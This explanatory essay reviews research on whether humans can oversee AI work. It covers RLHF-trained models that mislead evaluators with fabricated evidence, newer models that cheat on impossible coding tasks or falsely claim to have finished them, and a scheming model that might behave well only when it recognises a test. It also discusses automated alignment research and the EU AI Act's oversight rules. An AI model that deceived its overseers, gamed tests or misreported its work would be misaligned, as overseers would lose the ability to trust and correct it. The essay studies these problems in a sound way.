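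Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after this training, without knowing which version wrote them. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had the text and three minutes per question. The ten engineering and computer science students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

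| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | f before | f after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on answers of this kind | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of right answers barely changed. Even if the students had approved every correct program, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by at most 3.4 before the training and 2.1 after it.

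After training, the reading model still invented evidence, but the inventions were more persuasive. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was correct. Its answers also contained fewer contradictions, which removed a clue that readers had relied on. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students had to rely on their own few tests. One of its wrong programs passed all of those tests but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the full set, but the students could easily find its mistake.

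The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they had not become careless. Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models on correctness itself. Those models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the training rewarded, not the training method.

The models were much smaller than today's, and an evaluator given an hour might have caught much more. The programming model was also rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, not for winning anyone's approval, because the researchers had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests. The result is therefore evidence about a stand-in for approval, though the stand-in matched the students' verdicts nearly as well as the students' verdicts matched each other.

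Much newer models still misreport their work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and that GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29 percent of samples. These figures don't measure how often a person would have believed the model, so they can't be compared with the values of *f* in the table.

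### How careful research could add up to a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, are concerned with a particular plan for making very capable AI systems safe. Under this plan, AI agents do more and more of the research on alignment, and each generation of agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. The product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The obvious worry is that the agents might sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues assume that they don't, and argue that the plan could still fail:

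1. Developers can't measure the safety of a powerful system directly, because they can't put it where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial situation, and judge how much the result says about its behaviour in real use.
2. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements. Their approval then doesn't show that a judgement is right, and agents trained on it will learn their mistakes.
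3. Reviewers will find errors harder to spot in the agents' research than in people's. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
4. The findings will tend to be wrong together, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model, and the researchers share assumptions.
5. Scientists usually discover such errors when later work fails. An error in a safety assessment might come to light only after the company had released a dangerous system.

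So a company could have a large body of careful research, reviewed by honest people, and still release a dangerous system in good faith.

Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In one example from the paper, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model might read the name and behave well only for the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a human reviewer might not check for it.

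Splitting the work into smaller questions, as debate does, would not remove the need for judgement. Somebody would still have to decide how much we can learn about an ordinary large model from an experiment on a small one that researchers deliberately made deceptive. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they think it is an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

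The most original part of the argument concerns how the findings are combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that a new system isn't scheming, and all of which rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. They don't put numbers on this, but it's easy to do so. Suppose that, before anyone reads the papers, the system is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports one test, which a harmless system passes 90 percent of the time and a scheming one passes 30 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is harmless by 3. If the tests err independently, ten passes multiply the odds by:

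3^10 = 59,049

Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes all the tests useless, so that a scheming system passes them as often as a harmless one. Ten passes then multiply the odds by only:

1 / (0.05 + 0.95 / 3^10) ≈ 20

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if errors are independent | Chance of scheming with a 5% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
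| 1 | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 4.8% |
| 20 | About 1 in 3.5 billion | 4.8% |

The possible flaw hardly matters with one paper, but with ten, an assessor who ignores it will put the risk at about 1 in 59,000 when it is about 1 in 21. All ten papers may be accurate reports of well-run tests, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Ten more papers of the same kind would not help either. The assessor would do better to check whether the shared theory is true, or to look for a test that doesn't depend on it.

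An assessor could also ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would make the overlaps easier to see. But she would have to trust the agent's judgement of what is important.

The 5 percent is invented, and people are bad at estimating how likely it is that a whole field has made the same mistake. Still, any estimate above zero limits how much the papers can prove together, and an assessment that leaves out this possibility will overstate the evidence.

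Bowkis and colleagues explain how a safety assessment could go wrong, but not how often one would. They give plausible reasons to expect more hidden errors in the agents' research than in people's, but they don't measure either. People share assumptions too, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after experiments and a new theory counted against it.

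Safety assessments have already missed serious problems. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, and the company acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. People discovered the failure, and Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues fear that with a much more capable system, people might not be able to correct a failure after it happens.

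### Research that can be measured and research that can't

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is only a little more hopeful. In the subtitle of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he writes that "we have a real shot" and that there are a lot of ways to fail. He treats evaluating AI research as a central difficulty and distinguishes two ways of doing it. People can examine the research itself or how the system that produced it works and behaves.

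Carlsmith also distinguishes between empirical research, whose claims experiments can test, and conceptual research, which often has neither experiments nor formal methods to correct it. He thinks people can evaluate empirical alignment research much as they evaluate other science. They could therefore automate it first and use it to find better ways to supervise AI systems and see what goes on inside them. Those methods would then help people judge the conceptual research.

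A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that this leaves alignment at a permanent disadvantage. Companies that make AI systems more capable can check their progress against revenue or, later, the output of chip factories, while those who try to make the systems safe have only human judgement, which may be faulty. They also may not be able to recover from a failure.

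*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence for the optimistic half of Carlsmith's view. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on public tests, and the agent tried again. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained with the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

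Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers, according to Anthropic. The comparison was uneven because people couldn't see how an idea scored and then improve it, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

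This doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because the methods were judged by test scores rather than human approval. Chen and colleagues cite the argument and say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

Even here, much depended on judgement. The agents' methods had to preserve the models' general abilities, and a method failed this check only if a score fell by more than chance could explain. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed, because the test had so few questions that the check could reliably detect only larger drops. Chen and colleagues say this in an appendix, but someone who read only that the methods preserved general capability might not realise it.

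Claude models also fill almost every role in the study. They proposed the methods, checked the code for cheating, and in one set of tests acted as both examiner and judge. If they share a blind spot, several checks might miss the same problem. The public tests reduce this worry because some of them score answers by fixed rules.

For research that has no score to optimize, the best evidence so far is less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model access, computing power for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the agents wrote as they would a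 conference submission.

They had good reason not to send the papers to ordinary reviewers, who often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The original authors had spent months on the same question.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data. When those methods failed, it concluded that no such method would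 work. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the authors, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. The AI reviews listed a fatal flaw among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. Their own reviewing tool never accepted a draft, which was correct both times. But a program that rejected everything would have had the same record, so Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the tool recognises good research.

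Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Even so, their verdicts were clear, and when the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

The authors could see what was wrong with the agents' work, which matters for the dispute about oversight. The agents' errors were crude, and the agents had not hidden or misreported any results. In this respect, Carlsmith's hope that people who know a question well can judge an AI system's work on it looks reasonable for now. But such people are scarce, and each review took days. Better agents will presumably stop making the crude errors first, and the authors will then find the work harder to judge.

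### The legal duty to oversee

In some fields, the law requires people to oversee AI systems, whether or not anyone has shown that people can do this. The EU's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. There is often no formal check on whether those decisions were right. A system that writes research papers or safety assessments would not ordinarily count as high-risk under the Act.

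According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies an AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The supplier must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

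The organisation that uses the system is responsible for the other part. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them in that work. The article doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or how to measure it.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, border control and asylum authorities, even though a false match may do the most harm in those settings.

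None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. According to an annotated copy of *Article 14* on an independent website, the article now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. It takes effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

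Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that rules like these rest on a mistaken assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee the algorithms. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They tend to defer to automated advice, and when they do overrule it, they often overrule good advice. Green also argues that the rules can do harm. A human signature makes a faulty system look safe, so a public agency may adopt one that it would otherwise have rejected, and afterwards it can blame the person who signed.

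Working conditions make this worse. Green says overseers often have many cases and little time (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Wen's evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer and earned more for a correct verdict. Many officials probably have less time and no such reward.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it called human oversight and several other requirements "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks to safety and fundamental rights. The case for human oversight is good even if people don't judge each decision better than the system does. Someone has to be able to stop a system that has plainly gone wrong, such as one that rejects every applicant over fifty. That person may notice the pattern of rejections even if they couldn't say who should have got any particular job. An applicant who wants to complain also needs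 a person with the power to change the decision.

The Act also addresses part of Green's criticism, since it names automation bias and requires overseers to have competence and support, not just to sign off. Green accepts that better design can improve oversight, but he objects to relying on oversight without evidence. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its form of oversight works and have the public review its case.

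That proposal would fill the gap in Article 26, but it would be hard to carry out. An employer could test an overseer with planted errors, as the EduPanel researchers tested teachers, but the errors would have to be indisputable, such as rejecting an applicant for lacking a licence that she has. An overseer who caught all of these might still approve most of the system's subtler mistakes, and the employer couldn't test for those without an agreed list of them.
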